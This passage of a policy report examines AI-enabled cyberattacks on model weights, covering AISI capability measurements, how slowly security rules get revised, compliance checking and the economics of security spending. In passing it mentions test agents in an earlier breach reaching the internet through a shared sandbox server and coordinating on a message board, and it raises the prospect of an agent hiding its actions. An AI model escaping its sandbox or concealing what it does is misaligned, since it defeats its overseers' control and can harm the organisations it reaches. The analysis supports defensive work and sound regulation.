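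The newest models are also the hardest to measure this way. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test cannot show the model's limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the scores understate what models can do with more computing power. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

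Other researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of roughly five months, based on work done that June. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives Lyptus Research's estimates of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Peters and Lyptus both took their method from METR, and AISI's is similar. If human working time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for models, all these estimates have the same flaw, but they all put the doubling time at a matter of months.

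### Attacks on simulated networks

A real break-in takes many steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Nobody was defending the network, and the models started with some access to it.

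On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

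The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND assumed that amateurs, its weakest class of attacker, could spend up to $1,000 on an operation. An amateur could therefore afford the computing power for such an attack, but could not easily get the versions AISI tested, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public ones.

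The test was easier than a real attack in other ways. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team watched for intruders. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Still, AISI regards its results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human partner might have improved them.

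In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help.

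A dangerous ability spreads further once it appears in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. This forecast is less certain than the measured gap, because AISI warned that open models might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

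Rule-makers have roughly the length of the gap to revise a rule. If a new model shows that stronger protection is needed and the revision takes a year, attackers may have had an unrestricted equivalent for several months before the new rule applies.

### Why none of this counts thefts

AISI's tasks and ranges test parts of a break-in, with no human defenders. They do not measure successful thefts of model weights, which require a thief to find the weights, get access to them, copy out terabytes of data and avoid notice. A model that can complete tasks twice as long will not necessarily succeed in twice as many thefts, and there are too few known thefts to establish how task length and successful thefts are related.

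AI also helps some attackers more than others. A leading intelligence agency already employs people who can carry out a 12-hour hacking task, so a model mainly saves it labour, whereas a small criminal group may gain skills it never had. The measured growth is therefore probably a better guide to how long SL2 and SL3 protections will stay adequate than to the threat from the strongest states, which could already mount operations at SL5.

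### How long revisions take

The revision lag has three parts: noticing that the threat has changed, writing and approving a new rule, and giving companies time to comply. The table covers only the last two, so it understates the lag where officials were slow to start.

| Rule or standard | Time to write and approve | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical-plant cybersecurity guidance | Issued May 2009; still not updated in May 2020 | No revision to comply with; legal authority lapsed in July 2023 |
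| NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5 | 37 months from first public draft to final text (August 2017 to September 2020) | 12 months for existing federal systems |
| US electricity supply-chain standard, CIP-013 | 27 months from the regulator's order to its approval (July 2016 to October 2018) | About 24 months, to October 2020 |
| Payment card standard, version 4.0 | 46 months after version 3.2.1 (May 2018 to March 2022) | 24 months until the old version expired; 36 months for the last new requirements |
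| EU standards for high-risk AI systems | Requested May 2023, due April 2025, and late | Lawmakers postponed the related duties |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Nine months | Less than a month until the duty applied; another 12 months until fines |
| Anthropic's policy | Version 3.0 in February 2026, version 3.4 in July | Set by the company |
| SL5 standard | 12 months to a partial first draft (March 2025 to March 2026) | Readiness planned for 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate |

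The speed of a revision depends as much on its size as on who makes it. NIST published Revision 5 of its control catalogue more than seven years after Revision 4. But after a June 2025 executive order directed it to improve the catalogue's guidance on software updates, NIST published a limited revision that August, changing a few controls without reopening the whole text.

Industry bodies are not always faster than governments. The payment card companies set their security standard through their own council, yet almost seven years passed between the release of version 3.2.1 and the date when all of version 4's requirements took effect. The council allowed much of that time so that shops and payment processors could change their systems. A standard for a handful of AI developers could allow less time, except where it requires new buildings or chips.

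The EU's standards for high-risk AI missed the Commission's deadline. They mainly cover AI used in areas such as hiring and medical devices, not frontier models, but the delay shows the risk of passing a law first and leaving the technical detail to committees. The Code for frontier developers, which covers fewer companies and had a much shorter drafting period, avoided this problem.

### The chemical plants

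The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered about 3,300 American sites that held dangerous chemicals. They comprised 18 outcome-based standards (Mitch et al.), and government guidance explained what would satisfy them. The guidance included seven pages on cybersecurity, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020).

In May 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the government had not updated this guidance in more than ten years. Officials told GAO that the programme had no process for routinely reviewing it. GAO also criticised the training of the inspectors who checked sites' cybersecurity. Mitch and colleagues note that some of the companies covered no longer found the standards relevant.

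The programme's legal authority then expired on 28 July 2023. Congress had extended it four times before, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, but one senator's objection can stop a fast vote, and the Senate left for its summer break without passing the bill. Two days before the deadline, the Senate had blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

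The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect sites or make them follow their approved security plans. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* could only encourage sites to keep their protections. The programme had almost unanimous support in one chamber, and it ended without Congress deciding that it was unnecessary.

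### A simple model of the lag

Suppose attack capability doubles every *d* months and a revised rule takes effect *L* months after the threat changes. During the lag, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table uses AISI's two estimates for *d*.

| Revision lag (*L*) | Growth if capability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
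| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |
| 36 months | 23 times | About 200 times |

Suppose a rule is written when models can reliably complete 16-minute hacking tasks and takes effect 24 months later. By then, models could complete tasks of about two hours if their capabilities grew at the slower rate, or nine hours if they grew at the faster one. If the rule took effect after six months instead, the tasks would be between 27 and 39 minutes long.

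The formula also gives the longest lag that keeps growth within a chosen limit. Capability at most doubles if the lag is no longer than *d*, which is 4.7 months at AISI's faster rate. None of the government rules in the table has a lag that short.

Even with a short lag, rules fall behind threats if revisions are rare. Suppose a regulator starts a revision every 12 months and each takes six months to come into force, which is faster than almost any regulator in the table. Just before a new version applies, the current one is based on the threat as it was 18 months earlier. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, capability grows about 14-fold in that period.

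### What the model leaves out

AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and the faster estimate rests on little more than a year of data, so extending it over long lags is unreliable. CIP-013, for example, took about 50 months from order to enforcement. At the faster rate, the 16-minute task would grow about 1,600-fold in that time, to more than 400 hours, whereas AISI's longest task takes 12 hours.

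Task length also does not measure the ability to defeat a particular control. A login that requires a physical security key blocks an attacker with a stolen password, whether the attacker can handle 16-minute or nine-hour hacking tasks. Another control may fail completely once AI models learn one new technique. Protection tends to fail in steps, even though the growth model is smooth.

Old controls still stop many attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC issued advice on tools that use groups of AI agents to attack websites and networks automatically. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these tools mostly exploited weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured systems, so the NCSC wanted organisations to fix the basics before investing in AI defences. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations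 already had'* cites the NCSC's annual report, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts.

A ten-year-old rule that required these basics would still be useful, though its deadlines might now be too long. Version 4 of the payment card standard gives companies a month to install critical software updates, but after the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised fixing vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems within hours.

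Defenders use AI too. If attackers' capability doubles every *d* months and defenders' every *e* months, attackers' advantage grows by a factor of 2^(L/d − L/e) over a lag of *L* months. With attackers doubling every 4.7 months and defenders every 8, a 24-month lag increases the advantage about fourfold, compared with 34-fold if defenders did not improve. If both improve at the same rate, the advantage does not grow. But nobody has measured *e*, and a model that finds a flaw in minutes does not help until someone fixes the flaw on every affected machine.

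Rule-makers can also reduce the effect of a lag by writing for the threat they expect when the rule takes effect. But a regulator planning 24 months ahead has to choose between preparing for eightfold and 34-fold growth. If it chooses the higher figure and is wrong, companies pay for protection they don't yet need. That mistake matters less for a shielded building, which stays useful for decades, than for a restriction that slows research every day.

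### Faster ways to change a rule

Governments have several tools that don't require a new law or a full revision of existing rules. Each is faster because it gives up some of the consultation, certainty or democratic control that makes ordinary rules slow.

**Emergency directives** are the fastest kind of rule to issue. When the SolarWinds breach became public on 13 December 2020, CISA ordered federal agencies that same day to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day. But CISA can issue such orders only to civilian federal agencies. The Transportation Security Administration can issue urgent directives to private operators without public comment, as it did for pipelines, but they lapse after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies them. No federal statute expressly gives an agency the power to issue emergency directives on the security of frontier AI developers.

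Agencies that reinterpret existing rules to act faster can be blocked in court. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during regular inspections. To save time, it presented this as an interpretation of existing rules instead of following the normal procedure for making new ones. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the agency withdrew it in October, leaving water systems with no new requirement.

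**Adopting a standard by reference** means requiring companies to follow an outside document, such as NIST's catalogue, instead of repeating its contents in the rule. This saves drafting time at the start but not always later, because a US federal regulation can normally refer only to a specific edition. When the standard changes, the agency has to amend the regulation. This restriction prevents whoever writes the standard from changing the law without any official agreeing to it.

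Contracts allow more flexibility. The US Defense Department's standard clause requires contractors to follow whichever version of NIST SP 800-171, a related set of controls, is in force when the department invites bids. The government can still delay these automatic updates. In May 2024, as NIST was about to publish a new version, the department told contractors to stay on the old one so that they had time to prepare.

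**Delegated updates** let an official body change details that a legislature has left open. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the computing threshold that determines which models face the strictest duties. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Commission can use this power only for non-essential parts of a law, so it could not replace the duty of "adequate" protection with a requirement to reach SL4. California's arrangement is weaker, since a state department recommends new definitions each year but only the legislature can adopt them.

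The legislature also has to grant a delegated power before anyone can use it. The UK government announced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024, partly to let ministers update security duties without a new act each time. On 30 November 2026 the government was still planning to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a rule, but they don't guarantee that anyone will update it. Congress repeatedly extended the chemical programme's authority without requiring anyone to update the guidance. When the extensions stopped, the good parts of the programme disappeared along with the outdated ones. A safer version would set a deadline for review and keep the old rule in force until a replacement was ready.

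### Companies can move quickly in either direction

Companies don't face these legal obstacles. OpenAI, for example, introduced new testing rules about five weeks after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. At the model's faster rate, capability grows by less than a fifth in that time.

But the same freedom lets a company weaken a rule quickly. Anthropic needed no outside approval to exclude more insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 protections in 2025, or to drop its general commitment to pause in 2026. In the lag model, every revision brings a rule closer to the threat. If a company instead weakens its policy because a deadline is near or a competitor is ahead, a shorter lag removes the protection sooner.

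The slowness of public rules is partly a safeguard against this. A company that wants to weaken a regulation usually has to lobby in public and wait for the result while others object. California's law adds little such delay, since a developer may change its framework before publishing its reasons. A law could let companies strengthen a control at once but require notice before they weaken one. This would cause disputes over which changes count as weakening, because a company may remove an old control after finding a better one.

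Drafting speed also matters less for the most demanding protections, because they take so long to build. If a new kind of secure data centre takes 36 months to build, cutting the time to write the rule from 24 months to six would reduce the total from 60 months to 42, which is still far too long at either of AISI's rates. The same applies to the SL5 standard, despite its quick first draft.

Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, the situation for which they most want SL5 protection. A developer that waits for the final standard, or for a law based on it, before ordering chips and choosing a site would probably have such a model before it had a secure enough place to keep it.

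## How compliance is checked and whether it reduces breaches

Mitch and colleagues concluded from their American case studies that well-intentioned organisations may still fall short without independent checks. Honest companies can also be wrong about their own security. OpenAI, for example, thought it had secured a model's weights but had overlooked a copy.

### Six ways of checking

The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

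| Method | What the checker does | What it could find at an AI developer | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company signs a statement or fills in a questionnaire | Controls the company knows it lacks and admits to lacking | Forgotten copies of weights; lies |
| Desk audit | An outsider reads the company's plans and records | A missing security plan, or no list of who can access weights | Controls that exist only on paper |
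| Accredited outside assessor | An approved firm visits, inspects settings and interviews staff | Accounts with too much access; alarms that nobody answers | Systems outside the agreed scope; changes made after the visit |
| Continuous monitoring | Software reports settings, known flaws and unusual activity | A new internet connection or a large outbound transfer, within hours | Systems not connected to the monitor; theft that looks like normal work |
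| Resident inspector | An official works on the site all year | Ignored warnings; pressure to skip a check | Technical flaws that only specialist testing would reveal |
| Government penetration test | Government hackers try to break in, with permission | Routes to the weights that a real attacker could use | Routes the team did not try |

The Hugging Face breach shows how the methods differ. In early June 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have attested that its test agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. A desk auditor might have noticed that all the sandboxes shared a server connected to the internet, but only if the company's network diagram showed it. An on-site assessor could have traced the connections and asked about that server.

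Monitoring detected the problem on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. A resident inspector who saw the same alarm could have challenged that decision. Penetration testers working from inside a sandbox might have found the server's flaws before the agents did, but they would not have learned how staff respond to alarms during an important test.

Because each method misses different things, most regulators combine several. The NRC, for example, requires nuclear plants to report security events and performance figures, and sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems.

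Mitch and colleagues suggest that hackers from the National Security Agency or CISA, who already test defence contractors for free, could test AI developers too. These teams can use secret knowledge of how foreign agencies work, which private testers usually lack. But their reports would describe working ways to reach a developer's weights, so the government would have to guard the reports as carefully as the developer guards the weights.

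Mitch and colleagues also propose legal protection for employees who report violations. Staff often learn of problems long before an inspector could, as the OpenAI team did when it noticed the agents' message board in May.

### When outsiders tested what organisations claimed

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect patients' records. In HIPAA's early years, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) relied mainly on these organisations to assess themselves. In 2016 and 2017, its Office for Civil Rights audited 166 healthcare organisations and 41 of their contractors (HHS, *OCR Issues Audit Report on Health Care Industry Compliance*, 2020). These were desk audits, in which the office read each organisation's documents and scored its compliance from 1, for full compliance, to 5, for no serious attempt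 to comply (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2018).

The office checked, among other things, whether 63 healthcare organisations and all 41 contractors had properly analysed the risks to their electronic records. Only 14% of the healthcare organisations and 17% of the contractors had substantially done so, or about 16 of the 104, according to Bricker Graydon's *HHS OCR announces results of most recent round of HIPAA audits*. The shares were even lower for managing those risks, at 6% and 12%.

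The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Report on 2016-2017 HIPAA Audits* is strong evidence that most of the audited organisations had not done the security planning that the law required. It is weaker evidence that many lacked basic safeguards, which is how Mitch and colleagues interpret the audits. Only two of the eight requirements it covers, risk analysis and risk management, concern security, and the auditors never checked physical or technical protections, such as locks or encryption. A hospital's defences could have been better or worse than its documents suggested.

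The Defense Department has more direct evidence. It initially let contractors attest that they had the security controls needed to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Mitch and colleagues report that auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019 and found that the contractors applied these controls inconsistently. The failings included missing multi-factor authentication, poor handling of known vulnerabilities and weak protection of the information itself.

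Vague wording doesn't easily explain why multi-factor authentication was missing, because RAND lists it as a specific measure at SL1. Under version 2.0 of the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), many contractors must now pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract, which adds to the cost of bidding.

These cases suggest a risk in California's and New York's laws, which require frontier developers to follow their own security frameworks but don't require outside checks. Illinois will require such checks from 2027. Frontier developers have far more security expertise than a small clinic or parts supplier, so they may assess themselves better, but the breaches of 2026 suggest that they still miss basic problems.

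### How scanners certified a faulty shop

Outside checks don't help much if the checkers are lenient. The payment card industry requires online shops to pass a remote security scan every three months. Its standards council approves scanning companies after testing them on a trial site, and each shop chooses and pays the company that scans it.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a realistic online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of them, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before certification. The researchers submitted the shop to six scanning services, fixed only what each one demanded, and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

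| Price of the service | Approved by the council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two services using the same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. None detected that it sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. All six detected that anyone on the internet could reach its database, which should have meant automatic failure, but four certified the shop without requiring a repair.

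A shop that buys a scan mainly wants the certificate, so a strict scanning company risks losing customers to a lenient one. Rahaman and colleagues did not test whether this incentive caused the leniency they found. An AI developer that chose and paid its own assessor would create the same conflict of interest.

The researchers then ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This figure probably exaggerates the danger to customers, because the most common flaw, found at 63% of sites, was failing to check the integrity of outside scripts. Only 14% sent sensitive information without encryption, and 5% exposed a database. The researchers assumed, but did not confirm, that the sites had passed their scans.

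The experiment covered cheap automated scans, but a frontier developer could afford to have experts visit in person. Retailers with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit. But some retailers have suffered major breaches even after assessors marked them as compliant. Target, for example, lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

A regulator could use the researchers' method to check AI security assessors. With the developer's agreement, it could hide a dummy copy of model weights on a poorly protected server, or open a connection that the developer's rules forbid, and see whether the assessor noticed. An assessor who repeatedly missed these problems would lose accreditation. The trial would have to resemble real work, because the approved scanners had passed the council's own test.

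### Too few inspectors

HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, so HHS can't visit them all. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, at one point to 60, while complaints and breaches rose sharply (Mitch et al.). Healthcare Innovation's *OIG* (2024) puts the number of breaches reported for 2022 at 64,592, which affected 42 million people and would have meant more than 1,000 reports for each of 60 investigators.

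Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) reported that the HHS Office for Civil Rights had carried out no audits since 2017. Its earlier audits had assessed only eight of the 180 requirements in its audit plan. In *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, the HHS inspector general judged these audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

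A thorough check can also fail when there are too few staff to carry it out. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services before US agencies use them. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP could not keep up with the number of companies applying, and that some agencies avoided the delays by using uncertified services. An agency that wanted the latest AI model might do the same.

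Frontier AI would need far fewer inspectors. If 60 people had to oversee a million organisations, each would be responsible for about 17,000. If they had to oversee only 15 frontier developers, the upper end of the range that the EU Code's drafters expected, there would be four people for each developer. It would be harder to hire inspectors who understand these systems and give them the right to inspect the systems.

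The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest powers of the three bodies most likely to do this work, because the Commission can demand documents and fine companies. In the United States, CISA leads the government's security work with technology companies, but it has no general authority to inspect AI developers.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly tests what models can do, not how companies protect them. Mitch and colleagues think the center could run a security regime if it had more staff and money. It would also need a law allowing it to compel developers to admit inspectors, which it cannot currently do.

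### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have offered a private alternative to the resident inspector. In September 2026, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The White House Accord, which both companies signed later that month, also provides for an external auditor.

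An embedded evaluator could see events that no visitor would, such as an alarm on a Friday evening or an argument over whether to stop a test, but how much they saw would depend on the terms of their access. An evaluator who stayed all year on terms like those of METR's six-day visit to OpenAI would still see only what the company allowed.

Evaluators also need to be able to report problems to someone with the power to act on them. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant reports to the NRC, which can shut the plant down. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious weakness can tell the company's executives and perhaps its board, but if they disagree, the evaluator's main remaining options are to resign or go public. Confidentiality rules may prevent the evaluator from explaining the reasons for doing so.

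A useful agreement would therefore define in advance which systems the evaluator can enter without asking, whom the evaluator can warn outside the company, and who can dismiss the evaluator. It would also have to define whether the job covers the protection of weights, because a specialist in model behaviour may notice that an agent is hiding its actions but know little about data-centre hardware.

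### Fines, lost contracts and bad publicity

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators have three main ways to punish an organisation that fails a check: fining it, withdrawing a privilege such as a licence or contract, or publicising the failure. People can go to prison in the most serious cases, such as deliberately disclosing classified information.

Threatening to withdraw a licence or contract works only if the company needs it. A nuclear plant can't operate without its licence, but a technology company may decide that a government contract isn't worth the trouble. Publicity works only if customers care and can go elsewhere. The NRC publishes its enforcement actions, and HHS maintains a public list, known as the "wall of shame", of health-data breaches affecting more than 500 people. For AI developers, publicity could also discourage thorough searches like the one that led Anthropic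 to find and report its own breaches.

Regulators usually give an organisation a deadline to fix a problem, and reserve punishment for failures that are serious, repeated or deliberate. A quick repair protects people better than a long legal case, and companies that fear punishment may hide their mistakes. But if a first failure brings no penalty, a company can save money by leaving the problem unfixed until an inspector finds it.

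A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine is greater than *C*/*p*, where *C* is the amount the company saves by leaving out a control and *p* is the probability that a regulator will discover this and fine it. If the control costs $10 million and the chance of a fine is one in five, the fine must exceed $50 million.

In this example, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small unless the company had committed dozens of violations. The EU's maximum for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, which is more than enough if the Commission is willing to impose it. But if the company expected a fine in only one of every hundred cases, the fine would have to be $1 billion, above the EU's maximum, so a large legal maximum can't fully make up for a regulator that almost never acts.

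Fox reports in *OCR's HIPAA audit program lacked mettle, OIG says* that the Office for Civil Rights rarely opened a further review, even when a health-data audit found serious problems. Axios reported that the office had no established policy on when an audit should lead to a further review.

A regulator can avoid this by deciding the consequences in advance. In the illustrative scheme for AI that Mitch and colleagues propose, a developer would typically have 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one, with monthly meetings to check progress. If it missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000 for a moderate failure. For a critical failure, they would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day of delay, up to a cap of, for example, 2% of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt training until the developer fixed the problem. That might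 worry a frontier developer more than a fine, because its competitors would keep training.

### Whether mandates reduce breaches

Compliance checks can show that companies follow a rule, but not that the rule prevents theft. The best statistical evidence comes from American hospitals, because researchers can compare what security each hospital bought with whether it later had a breach.

Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a study that he and Kwon published in 2014, which followed 2,386 hospitals over five years. Using a statistical model of how soon breaches occur, they found that proactive security investments, made before a breach, were associated with lower breach rates than reactive ones, made in response to a breach, and were more cost-effective.

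They found, however, that proactive investments did more good when hospitals made them voluntarily than under outside pressure. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* suggests this may be because a hospital under a mandate tries to satisfy the rule instead of analysing its own threats. The summary adds that mandates did not seem to reduce what hospitals learned from reactive investments.

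This does not mean that mandates increase breaches. Hospitals that invest early by choice may have better managers, who would also prevent breaches in other ways. A mandate can also make more hospitals invest. Suppose all hospitals start with the same breach rate, and a voluntary measure cuts that rate by 20% but only a quarter of hospitals adopt it. Total breaches then fall by 5%. If a mandate makes every hospital adopt the measure but halves its effect, total breaches fall by 10%.

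Kwon and Johnson also found that the benefits were larger across a whole state than at an individual hospital, which suggests that one hospital's security helps protect others. Such spillovers strengthen the case for a mandate.

*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) examined encryption software and data breaches at 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised breach. After adjusting for hospital size, finances and other technology, hospitals with encryption software were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65), an increase of about a fifth.

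Miller and Tucker found a positive link between hospitals' use of encryption and breaches. This could be because hospitals with more to lose are more likely to buy encryption, so they tried to rule that out by using differences between state laws. Some states excused organisations from telling people about a breach if the data had been encrypted, which gave hospitals there an extra reason to buy the software that should have had little to do with their underlying risk. The link remained positive when the analysis used these differences.

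The researchers suggested that encryption may make staff less careful. One nurse in Detroit kept the username and password for her encrypted laptop with the computer, and a thief took both, along with the records of 28,400 patients. But they could not confirm that carelessness explained the pattern. The hospital survey recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much of its data was encrypted.

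Miller and Tucker also studied laws requiring organisations to disclose breaches and found no significant effect on publicised breaches. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 0.3. The laws could have prevented some breaches without reducing the number made public, because they also bring more breaches to light. Miller and Tucker cite earlier work by Romanosky and colleagues that found only weak effects on identity theft.

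A later University of Notre Dame study also found that hospitals with more security technology did not necessarily have fewer breaches (reported in Roddel, 2018, *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*). Together, these studies are a reason to doubt rules that require companies to buy a product without checking how they use it.

These studies provide much weaker evidence about a strict baseline for AI developers. Most of the publicised breaches that Miller and Tucker studied involved lost equipment, theft or fraud, and only eight involved hacking. None of the studies compared organisations under a demanding, regularly inspected baseline with similar organisations that had no baseline, and Mitch and colleagues lacked the data to rank the seven regimes they studied by results.

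There are too few frontier AI companies for researchers to repeat the hospital studies. If 15 developers suffered publicised breaches at the same rate as those hospitals, the whole group would have about one every three and a half years. A law that halved the rate would make that one every seven years, and researchers would need decades of data to distinguish the improvement from luck.

Regulators would therefore have to measure things that happen more often. They could record how long a developer takes to notice a mock theft, how many hidden copies of dummy weights it finds, and how often testers reach the real weights. Mitch and colleagues' illustrative scheme already includes quarterly reports on the time taken to detect and respond to incidents. If a regulator introduced a new requirement at different developers on different dates, it could compare each developer's results before and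 after the change and learn within a year or two whether the requirement had made the testers' job harder.

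## What security costs and who has reason to pay

Locked rooms, security staff, inspections and restrictions on research all cost money, and the company that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. A simple economic model gives a rough estimate of how much this externality could reduce security spending.

### How much a company would choose to spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published what became the classic model of security spending. An organisation that spends nothing extra has a chance *v* of a breach, which would cost it *L*. If it spends an extra *z*, the chance falls to *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection each dollar buys. The first dollars help most, and no amount of money brings the chance to zero.

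The organisation wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss (the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost), which is *z* + *vL*/(*az* + 1). An extra dollar reduces the expected loss by *avL*/(*az* + 1)². The organisation should stop when that saving has fallen to one dollar, which happens at

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen, and *a* is 0.05 per million dollars, so the first $20 million spent on security halves that chance. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $20 billion. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

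| Case | Loss counted | Spending | Chance of theft | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company counts only its own loss | $2 billion | $69 million | 4.5% | $964 million |
| Company counts everyone's loss | $20 billion | $263 million | 1.4% | $546 million |
| Law requires the higher spending, on controls that work half as well | $20 billion | $263 million | 2.6% | $791 million |

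The company in the first row has found the combination of spending and risk that costs it the least, but the resulting chance of theft is about three times as high as the public would want.

In the last row, officials have chosen controls that suit the company badly, so each dollar buys half as much protection. The mandate still leaves society better off than the company's free choice, and with these numbers it would do so as long as the required controls were at least 36% as effective per dollar as the company's own. But if the law required $1 billion of fully effective controls, the total would be about $1.08 billion, which is worse than leaving the choice to the company.

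In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include harm to outsiders. They showed that this harm never justifies extra spending of more than about 37% of outsiders' expected loss. In the example, that expected loss is $3.6 billion before any spending, so the ceiling is about $1.3 billion. The justified increase is only $194 million.

A regulator would have to guess the harm to society, but the square root in the formula reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If the harm were $80 billion rather than $5 billion, a 16-fold difference, the best spending would be $546 million rather than $121 million, a difference of about 4.5-fold.

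Another reason the formula fits the theft of weights less well is that it assumes every dollar buys a little more safety. An isolated network, for example, may give almost no protection until it is finished.

Later researchers relaxed some of the model's other assumptions. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, allowed for attackers who switch targets when they meet good defences. If a spy blocked by one developer steals a similar model from a competitor, the first developer's gain does not benefit the public. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, treated security as an asset that wears out over time and found that having such assets costs less than the classic model implied. This favours measures that last, such as a shielded building, over software defences that soon need replacing.

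### Pressure from rivals

Competition can push spending even lower. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the American think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights.

Suppose, in the invented example, that each dollar the developer spends on security also costs it a dollar in sales, because its products reach customers later than its rivals' do. The best amount for it to spend on security then falls from $69 million to $43 million, and the chance of theft rises to 6.3%.

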